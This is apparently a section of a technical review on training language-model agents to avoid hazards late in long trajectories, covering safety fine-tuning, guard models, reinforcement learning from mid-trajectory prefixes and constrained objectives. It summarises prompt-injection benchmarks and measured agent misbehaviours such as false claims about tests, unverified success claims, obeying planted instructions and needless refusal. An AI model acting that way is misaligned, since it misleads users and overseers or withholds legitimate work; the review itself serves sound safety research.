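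The source of the targets also matters. No attack succeeded on 30 harmful tasks when the targets came from Qwen3.5-9B itself, but 36.7% succeeded when they came from Kimi-K2.5. Developers should therefore try sampling safe actions from the agent's own model first. The advantage may be smaller in ordinary fine-tuning, which can adapt the agent to unfamiliar phrasing by changing its weights.

In all these safety examples, the safe action ends the run. Ending the run is right when the whole task is harmful, but it would be a poor training target for the cleanup at step 180.

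### Safety gained and work lost

Zhou and colleagues tested four open models on 50 scenarios derived from ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated tools. Fine-tuning raised the share of safe actions from 20% to 58% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to 78% for GLM-4-9B. Human raters also found that the trained agents met users' requirements more often. The judge of safety was GPT-4o, which had also selected the training targets, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. Its agreement with human annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.63 between the humans themselves. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.)

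*AgentDoG 1.5* first trains a guard, a separate model that labels a trajectory safe or unsafe, on only about 1,000 examples. The researchers chose these from a larger pool by estimating how much each would help the guard recognise risks. The agent itself trains on far more data. The guard filters the agent's safety trajectories, keeping 28,705 of 32,787, and the researchers add 50,000 benign ones.

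The table compares four versions of Qwen3.5-4B, in percent. AgentDyn, like AgentDojo, plants malicious instructions in tool results.

| Measure | Original | Benign data only | Benign and unfiltered safety data | Benign and filtered safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score | 57.5 | 45.6 | 31.9 | 20.3 |
| AgentHarm, refusals of harmful requests | 28.4 | 27.8 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| Agent-SafetyBench, safe runs | 34.4 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
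| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 10.5 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| AgentDojo, user's task completed under attack | 71.6 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 35.3 |
| AgentDyn, successful attacks | 12.1 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| AgentDyn, user's task completed under attack | 43.6 | 21.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 |

The safety data clearly made the agent refuse more harmful requests, and filtering helped. But most of the improvement on Agent-SafetyBench came from the benign data alone, which also accounts for the agent completing less work on AgentDojo.

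The AgentDyn results are more worrying. The safety targets required the agent to reject the planted instruction and still attempt the user's task, as the cleanup example does, but training on them was not enough to produce this behaviour. Under attack, the agent completed the user's task in only 2.5% of cases, down from 21.8% when trained on benign data alone. Even without an attack, its success rate fell from 25.0% to 6.1%. An agent that finishes so little gives an attack few chances to succeed, so the low attack success rate is weak evidence of better judgement.

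The project also trains agents by reinforcement learning, with the guard supplying a safety score S and the simulated environment a task score U. For planted instructions, the reward is

R = 0.25·U·S + 0.25·S + 0.5·U.

If both scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that finishes the task safely gets 1, one that finishes it but also obeys the planted instruction gets 0.5, and one that safely gives up gets 0.25. The formula discourages needless refusal, but it also scores unsafe success above safe failure. For an action as harmful as deleting production data, a developer would probably want safe failure to score higher.

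### Labels for when to intervene

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains only a guard. Before each action, the guard lets the agent continue, asks for clarification or stops it. In an unsafe trajectory, the training labels mark the first visible sign of risk, the violation, and the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm. The reward for each choice depends on where the step falls relative to these points.

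| Position of the step | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sign | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the first sign until the violation | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the violation, if the harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the violation, before the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

These labels would also help a developer decide where to end the prefix when building examples for an agent. If the prefix ends before the first sign of risk, the right action is to carry on, and the example teaches nothing about the hazard. If it ends after the last preventable step, the safe action comes too late to prevent the harm. In the cleanup example, deleting the rows is both the violation and the harm, so the prefix has to end before step 180.

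The training data also include 512 unsafe trajectories, each of which Gu and colleagues generated with a benign twin. The two trajectories are identical up to the violation and then differ in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient. The guard cannot tell them apart by length or topic, so it has to judge the action itself. An agent's training set could use the same design.

The 4-billion-parameter guard failed to intervene in time on 27.6% of unsafe trajectories and interrupted 20.0% of safe ones. False alarms add up over a long run, just as violations do. If the safe trajectories were nine steps long and false alarms were independent, only about 1% of safe runs would get through 180 steps without one. A guard also has fewer options than the agent, because it can block the cleanup command but cannot replace that command with one that cleans up only staging.

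### How long the examples need to be

The safety studies worked with short histories, or with limits that would exclude very long ones.

| Work | What it trains | Length of the histories |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | The agent | 0 to 9 steps, 2.6 on average |
| Dai and colleagues | An encoder that steers an unchanged agent | Several user requests |
| *AgentDoG 1.5* | A guard, then the agent | Capped at 16,384 tokens for the agent |
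| Gu and colleagues | A guard | Capped at 12,288 tokens |

If each step takes 300 tokens, a hazard at step 180 lies about 54,000 tokens into the trajectory. Keeping only the first 16,384 tokens would cut the trajectory off around step 54, so the hazard would be left out of training.

Longer training examples do not always make an agent more reliable. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 59,400 command-line trajectories. They kept only the beginning of each trajectory, up to one of four maximum lengths, and gave each trained agent eight attempts at every test task.

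| Tokens kept | Training hours | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10.2 | 78 | 24 |
| 8,192 | 21.7 | 97 | 25 |
| 12,288 | 35.4 | 111 | 29 |
| 16,384 | 50.8 | 110 | 26 |

Going from about 12,000 to 16,000 tokens added 15 hours of training but no successes. Successful runs grew longer, from 10.8 rounds of interaction to 12.7, which Dang and colleagues call over-persistence. The study did not measure safety, but needless steps would add to the total risk of a run.

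The researchers explain the plateau with a bound on how much worse the trained model imitates full trajectories than the best available model does. For examples cut at horizon H, the excess loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

B(H) + c·√((C(H) + log(2/δ)) / N).

B(H) is the loss from never seeing what happens after H, and it shrinks as H grows. C(H) is the complexity of what the model has to learn, which grows with H. N is the number of trajectories, and c is a constant. The bound suggests that longer examples help less when there are few of them, and there will probably be few examples with carefully built late hazards. Because the bound concerns imitation, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed or stay safe.

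A staged schedule did better than training on everything at full length, and took less training time. Dang and colleagues first trained on the opening 8,192 tokens of all trajectories, then continued to 16,384 tokens with half of the long ones. This gave 122 successful attempts after 39.1 hours of training. They chose the half whose later text the model already assigned the highest probability, but choosing the lowest-probability half gave 120, so the staging seems to matter more than the selection at this setting. The selection rule could still be a problem for safety data, because the model may assign low probability to the safe response to a late hazard, and the rule could then exclude it.

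In the study, longer examples also gave the model more actions to imitate, so these results don't show how long hazard examples should be. With a loss mask on the history, a hazard at step 180 lengthens the context but leaves the model only one action to learn.

A small test by Dai and colleagues comes closest to varying depth alone. They inserted zero, one, two, four or eight harmless requests, each with a read-only tool call, before the same final harmful request. Attacks on the agent with the encoder succeeded on two or three of the 30 tasks at every setting, with no trend. On the ten file-handling tasks alone, successes rose from none to two or three once any harmless requests came first. Because they did not repeat the test without the encoder, the results don't establish whether training made the agent more robust to long trajectories. Eight requests is also far short of 180 steps.

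The test also varied the hazard's depth only after training. Neither Zhou and colleagues, Dai and colleagues, nor *AgentDoG 1.5* compared agents trained on the same hazards at different depths. That comparison would require training three agents on the same hazards and target actions, with every hazard at step 5 for one agent, step 50 for another and step 180 for the third, then testing each agent at all three depths. If the agent trained at step 5 did as well at step 180 as the others, developers could replace most long examples with short ones.

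## Starting reinforcement learning from the middle of a trajectory

Supervised fine-tuning shows an agent one safe action for each late hazard. Reinforcement learning lets the agent try several actions of its own and learn from the results, but only if its rollouts reach the hazard. A developer can ensure this by starting the rollouts partway through a recorded trajectory, just before the hazard.

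### What fresh rollouts waste

Suppose a hazard lies near the end of a 200-step task and 2% of rollouts reach it, while the rest fail earlier or finish the task by another route. In a group of 16 fresh rollouts, the probability that none reach the hazard is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%.

Reaching the hazard isn't enough, because GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group. Suppose the agent commits the violation in 10% of the cases where it reaches the hazard. Then only 0.2% of fresh rollouts contain the violation, and only about 3% of groups contain one or more. If all 16 rollouts start at the hazard, the probability that the group contains both safe and unsafe outcomes is

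1 − 0.9¹⁶ − 0.1¹⁶ ≈ 81%.

Late starts also make each rollout shorter. Sixteen full rollouts take 3,200 steps, while sixteen that continue from step 190 take 160. The developer would need about 800 fresh rollouts, or 160,000 steps, to observe the hazard 16 times. Starting late therefore cuts the number of steps by a factor of 20 because the rollouts are shorter, and by a further factor of 50 because every rollout reaches the hazard.

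Actual savings are much smaller because the model still has to read the prefix and the environment still has to get to step 190. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) started some of its coding agents' rollouts from prefixes. The average training step got 12% shorter for a 14-billion-parameter model and 9% shorter for a 32-billion-parameter one. The agents also learned more from each training step, which was the larger benefit. The smaller model matched the best score of ordinary training in 66 hours instead of 133.

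### From prefix to update

The developer first selects a prefix. In the earlier example of an agent that must not modify production data, the prefix would run from the user's request through the result of step 179, just before the agent decides whether to run the cleanup command.

The developer then restores the environment. If the context shows that the agent edited a query at step 40, the edited file must exist when the agent looks for it. *Belayer* (2026), which deals with fault tolerance in agent training, defines a valid prefix after step k as

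Pₖ = (Lₖ, Fₖ, Rₖ),

where Lₖ is the logged context, Fₖ the state of the file system and Rₖ the state of running software. The developer can save Fₖ and Rₖ as a snapshot or rebuild them by running the recorded commands again. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, chose to rebuild because a snapshot at every step would take too much storage. Zhu and colleagues also rebuild, by passing the agent's saved responses through the program that normally executes its actions. By their estimate, the stored text takes up at most about 16 megabytes.

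Next, the current agent generates several continuations from the same point. Each needs its own copy of the environment, or deletions in one would affect the others. A scoring rule then rates each continuation. In the cleanup example, it could give 1 to a continuation that cleans up staging and leaves production alone, and 0 to any other.

Finally, the update applies each rollout's advantage to its newly generated tokens only. Leaving out clipping and normalisation, the loss is

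−Σᵢ Aᵢ Σ_{t ≥ c} log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ),

where Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, aᵢₜ is its token at position t, sᵢₜ is all the text before that token, and c is the position of the first new token. Every token in the continuation still gets the same advantage, a problem that step-level credit assignment addresses.

### Why replayed tokens stay out of the loss

Suppose the agent did something careless at step 150 of the prefix, and one continuation avoids the violation anyway. Applying that continuation's positive advantage to the whole trajectory would make the careless step more likely. A continuation that ends in a violation would likewise make the sound steps in the prefix less likely. Neither change would be justified, because every rollout in the group has the same prefix, so differences between their scores don't show whether its steps were good.

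In the simplest form of GRPO, these errors cancel because the prefix tokens are identical in every rollout and the group's advantages sum to zero. The original version of GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its length, which gives the prefix more weight in short rollouts, so the errors don't cancel. They also don't cancel if the developer computes the advantages and then drops some rollouts, such as those that ran out of time. Masking the prefix avoids the problem in every version.

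Masking matters even more when the prefix contains text that the agent would rarely produce. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning directly on such text with masking it and using it only as a starting point. Training directly on the text led to noisier updates and signs of instability, and masking avoided both.

### MiRL: practice where the agent goes wrong

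Tian and colleagues applied the method to agents that work at a command line. They began with error profiling, a search for mistakes that recur across tasks. They ran Qwen3.5-4B twice in each of 2,017 environments, which consisted of a task, an isolated computer system and a set of tests. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, checked every proposed step and replaced those that seemed likely to lead to failure, so that the run could continue and reveal later mistakes.

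This process flagged 12,746 steps, which Claude Opus 5 sorted by type of mistake. Eight types accounted for 52.1% of the flagged steps, and at least one of the eight occurred in 75.4% of the environments. The last column shows which types the researchers measured again after training.

| Misbehaviour | Share of flagged steps | Share of environments | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes false claims about tests | 15.4% | 46.7% | Yes |
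| Repeats unnecessary checks | 11.5% | 42.2% | No |
| Retries without fixing the cause | 11.2% | 36.5% | Yes |
| Fails to produce runnable commands | 5.1% | 19.4% | Yes |
| Kills processes without checking their identities | 4.7% | 14.0% | No |
| Treats guesses as facts | 2.5% | 11.0% | No |
| Claims success without verification | 1.7% | 8.9% | No |
| Prints a binary file as text | 1.4% | 6.9% | Yes |

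The researchers sampled 80 prefixes for each type, 640 in all, each ending just before the mistake. They reran the recorded commands in a fresh system and kept a prefix only if every command returned exactly the same output. This left 219 prefixes from 189 environments.

During training, the agent generated 16 continuations from each prefix. A continuation earned a reward of 1 only if the finished work passed the tests and if a judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found that the agent had avoided the misbehaviour in the first five steps after the prefix. If the reward depended only on the tests, an agent that claimed success without checking would still earn it whenever its work happened to be correct. Five steps may be too few for a safety hazard, because an agent could delay a violation until the sixth step and the tests might not detect it.

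Tian and colleagues tested the trained agent on 20 unseen prefixes for each of four misbehaviours, letting it continue from each prefix 16 times. It repeated the misbehaviours 43% to 57% less often on average, depending on the judge. False claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% according to the judge used in training, and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to a different judge. The agreement between the two judges makes it less likely that the agent had merely learned to satisfy the one used in training. Printing binary files, which was rare to begin with, stayed at about 5%.

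Rewarding task success alone did not have this effect. TMax-4B was trained from the same base model on many more environments, but it always started at the beginning of a task and got no reward for avoiding misbehaviour. Its rate of false claims fell only to 22.5%, and it printed binary files about five times as often as the base model.

Most of these misbehaviours concern reliability. Of the four the researchers measured, false claims about tests are the closest to a safety problem. The agent runs a check that doesn't test the behaviour it claims to test, so a user might trust work that nobody has verified. Killing processes without identifying them is closer to a harmful action, but the researchers didn't measure it because too few of its prefixes survived the replay check.

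They also added the parts of the method one at a time. The table gives scores in percent on two benchmarks of command-line tasks.

| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments, from the start of the task | 43.4 | 17.6 |
| Environments with the misbehaviours, from the start of the task | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| The same environments, from the prefixes | 45.3 | 18.0 |
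| The same, with the reward for avoiding the misbehaviour | 51.8 | 21.3 |

Choosing environments where the agent had gone wrong lowered its scores at first, because those environments were harder. The share of groups in which every rollout failed rose from 27.3% to 42.9%. Starting from the prefixes then added 7.9 points on the first benchmark and 1.5 on the second, and the behaviour reward added another 6.5 and 3.3. The 1.5-point gain is weak evidence because it equals little more than one of the benchmark's 89 tasks and because the researchers trained each version only once. The comparison measures only task success, so it doesn't show which part of the method reduced the misbehaviour.

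With the full method, 42.2% of groups still contained no rewarded rollout. Starting near a mistake makes the relevant decision come up often, but under a strict reward every rollout in a group can still go unrewarded, which leaves no reward differences to learn from. Including error profiling, the method used about as many GPU-hours as training on random environments from the start, so its advantage at that scale was better learning for similar compute. Training runs stopped at 64 tool calls, and the experiments did not compare early prefixes with late ones.

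### Choosing where to cut

The distance between the end of the prefix and the hazard affects how much a group can teach. If each of N rollouts succeeds with probability p, the group contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ,

which is highest when p is 50%. Zhu and colleagues adjust their prefixes to stay near that point. The agent first makes eight fresh attempts at a task. If only one or two succeed, later attempts start with part of a successful trajectory. If six or seven succeed, later attempts start with part of a failed one, which makes the task harder. A controller lengthens or shortens the replayed part when the success rate drifts more than three points from 50%.

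This adjustment matters because the agent changes during training. In a test on mathematics problems, prefixes of a fixed length brought the hardest tasks to a success rate of 36% and the easiest to 65%. With the controller, the average success rates all fell between 46% and 52%. Training with the controller converged after 110 steps, compared with 131 with fixed-length prefixes and 211 without prefixes.

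A developer could use the same idea for safety by moving the starting point until about half the continuations commit the violation. This gets harder as the agent improves. Once the violation rate at a hazard falls to 1%, a group of 16 continuations has only a 15% chance of containing a violation. Acceptable rates for long runs can be far below 1%, so the developer must keep finding starting points from which the agent still fails.

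Setlur and colleagues tested whether training a model to finish partial solutions also makes it better at solving problems from the start. Their method, PrefixRL, trains on mathematics problems that the model almost never solves. They sampled solutions until they had a correct one for each of 1,000 problems, then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The model trained on the resulting 3,000 partly solved problems and the 1,000 originals. PrefixRL reached the same training reward as the best alternative with about half the compute, even counting the compute used to find the solutions.

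In another experiment, the model trained only on partly solved math problems but also got better at solving the original problems from the start. It improved first on problems with prefixes slightly shorter than those in training, and later on problems with no prefix. The improvement took longer when all the training prefixes were very long. If the same happened with agents, practice at step 190 could make them safer at step 100, but this would need to be tested because the experiment used only math problems.

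The researchers also prove that adding prefixes does not change the goal of training. A model that earns the highest possible reward on the mixture of partly solved and original problems also does so on the originals. The proof assumes that every prefix comes from a correct solution that some model of the same kind could produce, so it doesn't apply to prefixes that already contain a mistake.

### Recovering from unsafe reasoning

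MiRL's prefixes end before the mistake, so the agent practises avoiding it. Other methods start from a point after the model has begun to reason unsafely, so it practises recovering. The experiments so far have mostly used models that reason at length and then give a single answer, without using tools.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first showed that reasoning models tend to follow bad reasoning. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five models and made the other four continue from it. The four models' average safety score fell by about a third.

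Their training method, RECAP, inserts unsafe reasoning after harmful requests and needlessly cautious reasoning after harmless ones. The model earns the reward only if it abandons the inserted reasoning and responds appropriately. The loss covers only the text the model writes itself. The table compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with RECAP to one trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning without insertions. Higher scores are better on every measure.

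| Measure | Without insertions | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on harmful requests with unsafe reasoning inserted | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Safety on disguised harmful requests, nothing inserted | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests that look harmful | 78.0 | 91.9 |

RECAP also trains the model to overcome unnecessary caution, so the model became less prone to over-refusal as well as safer. When Peng and colleagues inserted safe reasoning after harmful requests, the model did worse than with no insertion. It could earn the reward by continuing the safe reasoning, so the training did little to teach it to correct mistakes.

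*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the unsafe reasoning from the model being trained. A guard model reads the reasoning as the model writes it and labels each token safe or unsafe. After two unsafe labels in a row, the researchers cut the reasoning at the first unsafe token and store it as a prefix. Later rollouts start from the stored prefixes, and new prefixes replace the oldest ones when the store is full. The researchers don't collect prefixes from rollouts that started from a stored prefix, because errors could then build on earlier errors.

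The next table shows the percentage of disguised harmful requests that each model handled safely, with nothing inserted.

| Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |

Self-ReSET also did better against reasoning that drifts gradually towards harm, although the two DeepSeek models still recovered in only 23.5% and 37.0% of those cases. In another test, the model had to continue from unsafe reasoning of varying length. Its ability to recover stayed fairly stable, but the test only covered reasoning within a single answer, not across an agent's steps.

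Recovery is less valuable for an agent that acts, because it can't undo a deletion by changing its mind. As with fine-tuning examples, prefixes for recovery training should end while the harm is still preventable, unless the goal is to teach the agent to respond usefully to harm already done, such as by reporting it and stopping.

### Whose mistakes to practise on

A prefix can come from the current model, an earlier version of it, a stronger model or a generator that writes prefixes.

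| Source of the prefix | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | Zhang and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues | Matches situations the model now gets into | Rare hazards stay rare |
| Earlier version | Tian and colleagues | The developer can collect and check the prefixes once | The model may stop making the same mistakes |
| Stronger model | Setlur and colleagues, in part | Reaches states the trained model can't | The history may look unfamiliar |
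| Generator | Peng and colleagues | Can produce any chosen mistake | The mistake may be unrealistic |

MiRL doesn't fit neatly into one row because its prefixes come from the agent before training but include the larger model's corrections. Without those corrections, many runs would probably have gone wrong before reaching the later mistakes. The drawback is that the trained agent learns to continue from a history with fewer mistakes than it would produce on its own.

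Results conflict on how closely a prefix must match the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues found that fixed prefixes from another model gave Qwen3-8B no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. But when Peng and colleagues trained a related model, Qwen3-4B, on fixed prefixes, its score on disguised requests rose from 80.7 to 90.7. Prefixes from a small Llama model raised it almost as much, to 89.9. Unlike RECAP, Self-ReSET also refreshes its prefixes during training, and it chooses where to cut them differently, so using the model's own mistakes may not explain its better results.

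Which model wrote a prefix may matter less when the prefix is correct. Setlur and colleagues trained a Llama model on partial solutions from a Qwen model, and this worked about as well as using the Llama model's own. A long, competent history from another agent could therefore be a reasonable starting point for training on a late hazard, even if a developer inserted the hazard by hand. When the prefix contains a mistake, it seems safer to use mistakes the current model made and to replace them with new ones as the model changes.

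If new prefixes always replace the oldest ones in the store, it will eventually lose rare hazards that the agent has not encountered again, even if the agent would still fail on them. A developer could keep a separate set of prefixes with rare, severe hazards, test the agent on them from time to time, and put any that still cause violations back into training.

### When the prefix is too far gone

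Some methods need a teacher to show the model how to continue safely from an unsafe prefix. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how far into the prefix such a teacher remains reliable. The teacher is the same base model as the student, with extra safety guidelines in its prompt. The student is trained by distillation, learning to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. This differs from reinforcement learning from prefixes, but anyone using either method needs to know when recovery is still feasible.

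The researchers define the teacher rescue rate at length t as the probability that a response is safe when the student writes the first t tokens and the teacher writes the rest. Early in training, this rate falls sharply as t increases. Once the student has written enough of a harmful answer, the teacher tends to continue it despite the guidelines, so the student would learn from a bad training signal.

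EOPSA therefore limits how much the student writes. From limits of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens, it chooses the longest at which the teacher rescues at least 75% of responses. Training began with a limit of 128 tokens and moved to 1,024 at step 50, by which time the student had become safer. With this schedule, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached an average safety score of 86.1. Fixed limits of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens gave 84.2, 85.1 and 82.8.

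A teacher may stay reliable past 1,000 tokens of an agent's history. The student's text was often unsafe early in training, while an agent's prefix may contain 50,000 tokens of harmless work. The same test would still be useful for agents. Before using a prefix, a developer could have the teacher continue from it several times and discard it if the teacher usually fails. Reinforcement learning without a teacher also needs prefixes from which some continuations recover.

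Discarding hopeless prefixes can also leave out difficult cases. During error profiling, Tian and colleagues abandoned a run if the larger model failed three times to correct a step. Such failures may occur in the situations where an agent most needs training.

### Environments that replay cannot restore

MiRL lost 66% of its prefixes because at least one command in each returned a different output when replayed. Outputs can change with the time, random choices or the state of a network. Zhu and colleagues saw no failures specific to replay in their coding environments, but they caution that this result depends on the tools.

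Longer prefixes are harder to replay exactly. If each command independently has a 99% chance of returning the same output, a 20-step prefix replays exactly about 82% of the time and a 190-step prefix only about 15%. A training set that relies on exact replay may therefore contain few of the late-trajectory hazards it was meant to cover.

The surviving tasks also differ in kind from those the check removes, because editing local files is easy to repeat, while browsing live websites, coordinating with other people and managing running services are not. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the check may bias their data. The removed tasks could be especially important for safety, because they include those in which an agent affects systems outside its own container.

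Identical outputs don't prove that the environment is the same, because a command can start a background process or change a setting without printing anything. But a different timestamp may be harmless, and rejecting the prefix because of it would waste data. A better check would compare the files, processes and permissions that matter for the hazard.

Restoring a snapshot of the container avoids rerunning the commands that led to that point in the trajectory. Saving a snapshot only before each suspected hazard would take much less storage than saving one at every step. But a container snapshot can't restore an outside mail server or unsend a message the agent has sent. For tasks that involve outside services, the developer needs simulated services that can be returned to an earlier state.

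### Recovering without learning to avoid

Masking the prefix keeps the agent from learning the wrong lesson from it, but the agent also learns nothing directly about the earlier actions that led to the starting point. Suppose that at step 150 an agent requests administrator access it doesn't need, and at step 180 it misuses that access. Training from step 179 can teach the agent not to misuse the access while leaving it just as likely to request the access next time.

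Peng and colleagues found a related problem when they varied the share of harmful requests with inserted reasoning. The model was safest at intermediate shares and less safe when every harmful request had an insertion, because it had learned to correct unsafe reasoning but had too little practice in starting safely on its own. They settled on inserting reasoning in half the cases. Longer insertions helped up to about 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined.

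When training agents, a developer can mix late starts with complete rollouts and starts from earlier points in the same trajectory. In the example, some rollouts would begin at step 149, before the request for access, with a reward that penalises the agent for acquiring unnecessary privileges even if it never misuses them. If the reward depends only on the final outcome, an agent that gets the access and then behaves well scores as highly as one that never asked for it.

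## How discounting and constraints weight a late violation

If an agent requests administrator access at step 150 and misuses it at step 180, the penalty for the misuse should also discourage the request. How strongly a late penalty affects an early choice depends on how the training objective weights distant steps.

### The discounted return

Many reinforcement learning methods judge a choice by its discounted return. This is the sum of the rewards that follow, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

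Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

A penalty k steps away therefore keeps a fraction γᵏ of its weight.

| Steps until the violation | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 67% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 400 has almost no weight at the start of the run, but the decision just before it carries nearly the full penalty. Discounting therefore mainly weakens training on early choices that set up late violations, and hardly affects training on the final action.

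Suppose an agent can skip a backup at step 10, saving effort worth an immediate reward of 0.1. Without the backup, a cleanup at step 400 destroys data and brings a penalty of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that penalty counts for about 0.02 at step 10, so skipping the backup gives the higher return. With γ at 0.999, it counts for about 0.68, and making the backup gives the higher return. If the benefit of skipping also arrived at step 400, discounting would shrink both amounts by the same factor and would not change the choice. Discounting therefore favours harmful early choices mainly when their benefits arrive well before the harm.

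Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, write that an action's effects beyond about 1/(1 − γ) steps are effectively forgotten, where γ is the discount factor. This horizon is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Raising γ extends the horizon but makes the training signal noisier, and they cite reports that deep reinforcement learning algorithms typically break down when γ gets too close to one.

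Basic GRPO does not discount, so an early choice that set up a late violation gets the same negative advantage as the violation itself.

### Limits on cost

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost cₜ and a limit d. The agent should maximise its expected reward subject to

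E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d.

If the cost is 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, d is the acceptable number of violations per run. Choosing d is often easier than choosing a penalty, which requires the developer to guess how much task reward a violation is worth.

The Lagrangian method finds the penalty during training. It solves

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where π is the agent's policy, J_R its expected reward, J_C its expected cost and λ the weight on the cost. Training raises λ while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the method doesn't guarantee the safety of any individual trajectory.

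The developer can limit the discounted cost, the total cost of an episode, or the average cost per step. The table shows how each measure counts a single violation at step 400 of every 400-step run.

| Measure | Formula | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted total, γ = 0.99 | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] | 0.018 |
| Episode total | E[Σ cₜ] | 1 |
| Average per step | E[Σ cₜ] / N, for N steps | 0.0025 |

Suppose the developer sets a limit of 0.05, intending to allow violations in at most 5% of runs. This agent violates in every run and still meets the discounted limit. The Lagrangian method would then lower λ towards zero, removing the rest of the penalty. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2023) also objects that discounted costs favour policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term.

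One proposal is to limit the average cost per step instead, which weights all steps equally. But this limit must be scaled to the length of the run. A limit of 0.000125 violations per step allows 0.05 violations over 400 steps and 0.5 over 4,000. An agent could also lower its average by adding harmless steps. The formal definition takes the average as the number of steps goes to infinity, so any finite number of violations counts as zero.

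A limit on average cost suits costs that recur. Zhang and Ross used one to keep simulated robots below a set average speed in runs of up to 1,000 steps, and the robots still earned high rewards. For a single irreversible act, such as deleting a database, a limit on the total cost over an episode is more appropriate.

Removing the discount can make training harder. *SaFormer* (2023) compared methods that learn simulated robot control, and every baseline failed to meet the undiscounted limits. Two of the baselines were extremely unstable without a cost discount.

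All three limits apply to an expectation, so a policy can meet them and still cause rare disasters. An agent that deletes 100 files in 1% of runs and none in the rest meets a limit of one deleted file per run on average. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that an optimal policy under such a limit may mix rare catastrophes with frequent excessive caution.

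The expectation also averages over starting states, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) emphasises. If 90% of training tasks are short and always safe, and the other 10% are long with a 40% violation rate, the overall rate is 4%, which meets a 5% limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* learns a separate λ for each starting state. A simpler version for long-running agents would set a separate limit for each range of depths.

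### Separate discounts and larger late penalties

Ma and colleagues write the constrained problem with separate discount factors for reward and cost. With 0.99 for reward and 0.999 for cost, a violation at step 400 counts 67% as much as one at the start of the run.

The reward for finishing at step 400 keeps only 1.8% of its value when discounted back to the start. At the start, the cost weighs about 37 times as much relative to the reward as it would with equal discounts. Ten steps before the end, it weighs only about 1.1 times as much. An agent could learn to avoid a long task at the outset even though it would accept the same risk near the end. Using the same high discount factor for reward and cost, or discounting neither, avoids this conflict.

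Another option is to make the penalty larger at later steps. There seems to be no published test of this on language-model agents, but the main problems follow from arithmetic. To cancel a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty at step 400 must be about 56 times the penalty at the start. The decision just before the violation then faces about 55 times the starting penalty, which could make the agent too cautious late in a run. If the penalty grows faster than the discount shrinks it, the agent has a reason to take its risks early or to stop before the penalty gets large.

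Basic GRPO has no discount, so a late penalty doesn't need to be larger to offset one, and making it larger may have no effect. Suppose one of 16 rollouts commits a violation and the other 15 get the same score. After normalisation, the violating rollout's advantage is −√15, or about −3.87, whether the penalty was 1 or 56. The larger penalty matters only in groups with more varied scores, where it can outweigh differences in task success.

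### A running record of cost

An agent can manage a safety budget better if it knows how much remains. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to what the agent observes, starting from z₀ = d and updating it by

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − lₜ) / γ_l,

where lₜ is the safety cost at step t and γ_l is the safety discount factor. Once z falls below zero, every later step costs a fixed amount n in place of the usual task cost.

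Dividing the remaining budget by the discount factor γ_l at each step makes it grow. With γ_l at 0.99, a budget of 1 becomes about 56 after 400 safe steps, so the agent could then commit dozens of violations without exceeding it. The late violation therefore counts as little as it would under an ordinary discounted limit. Setting γ_l to 1 keeps the budget constant until the agent commits a violation.

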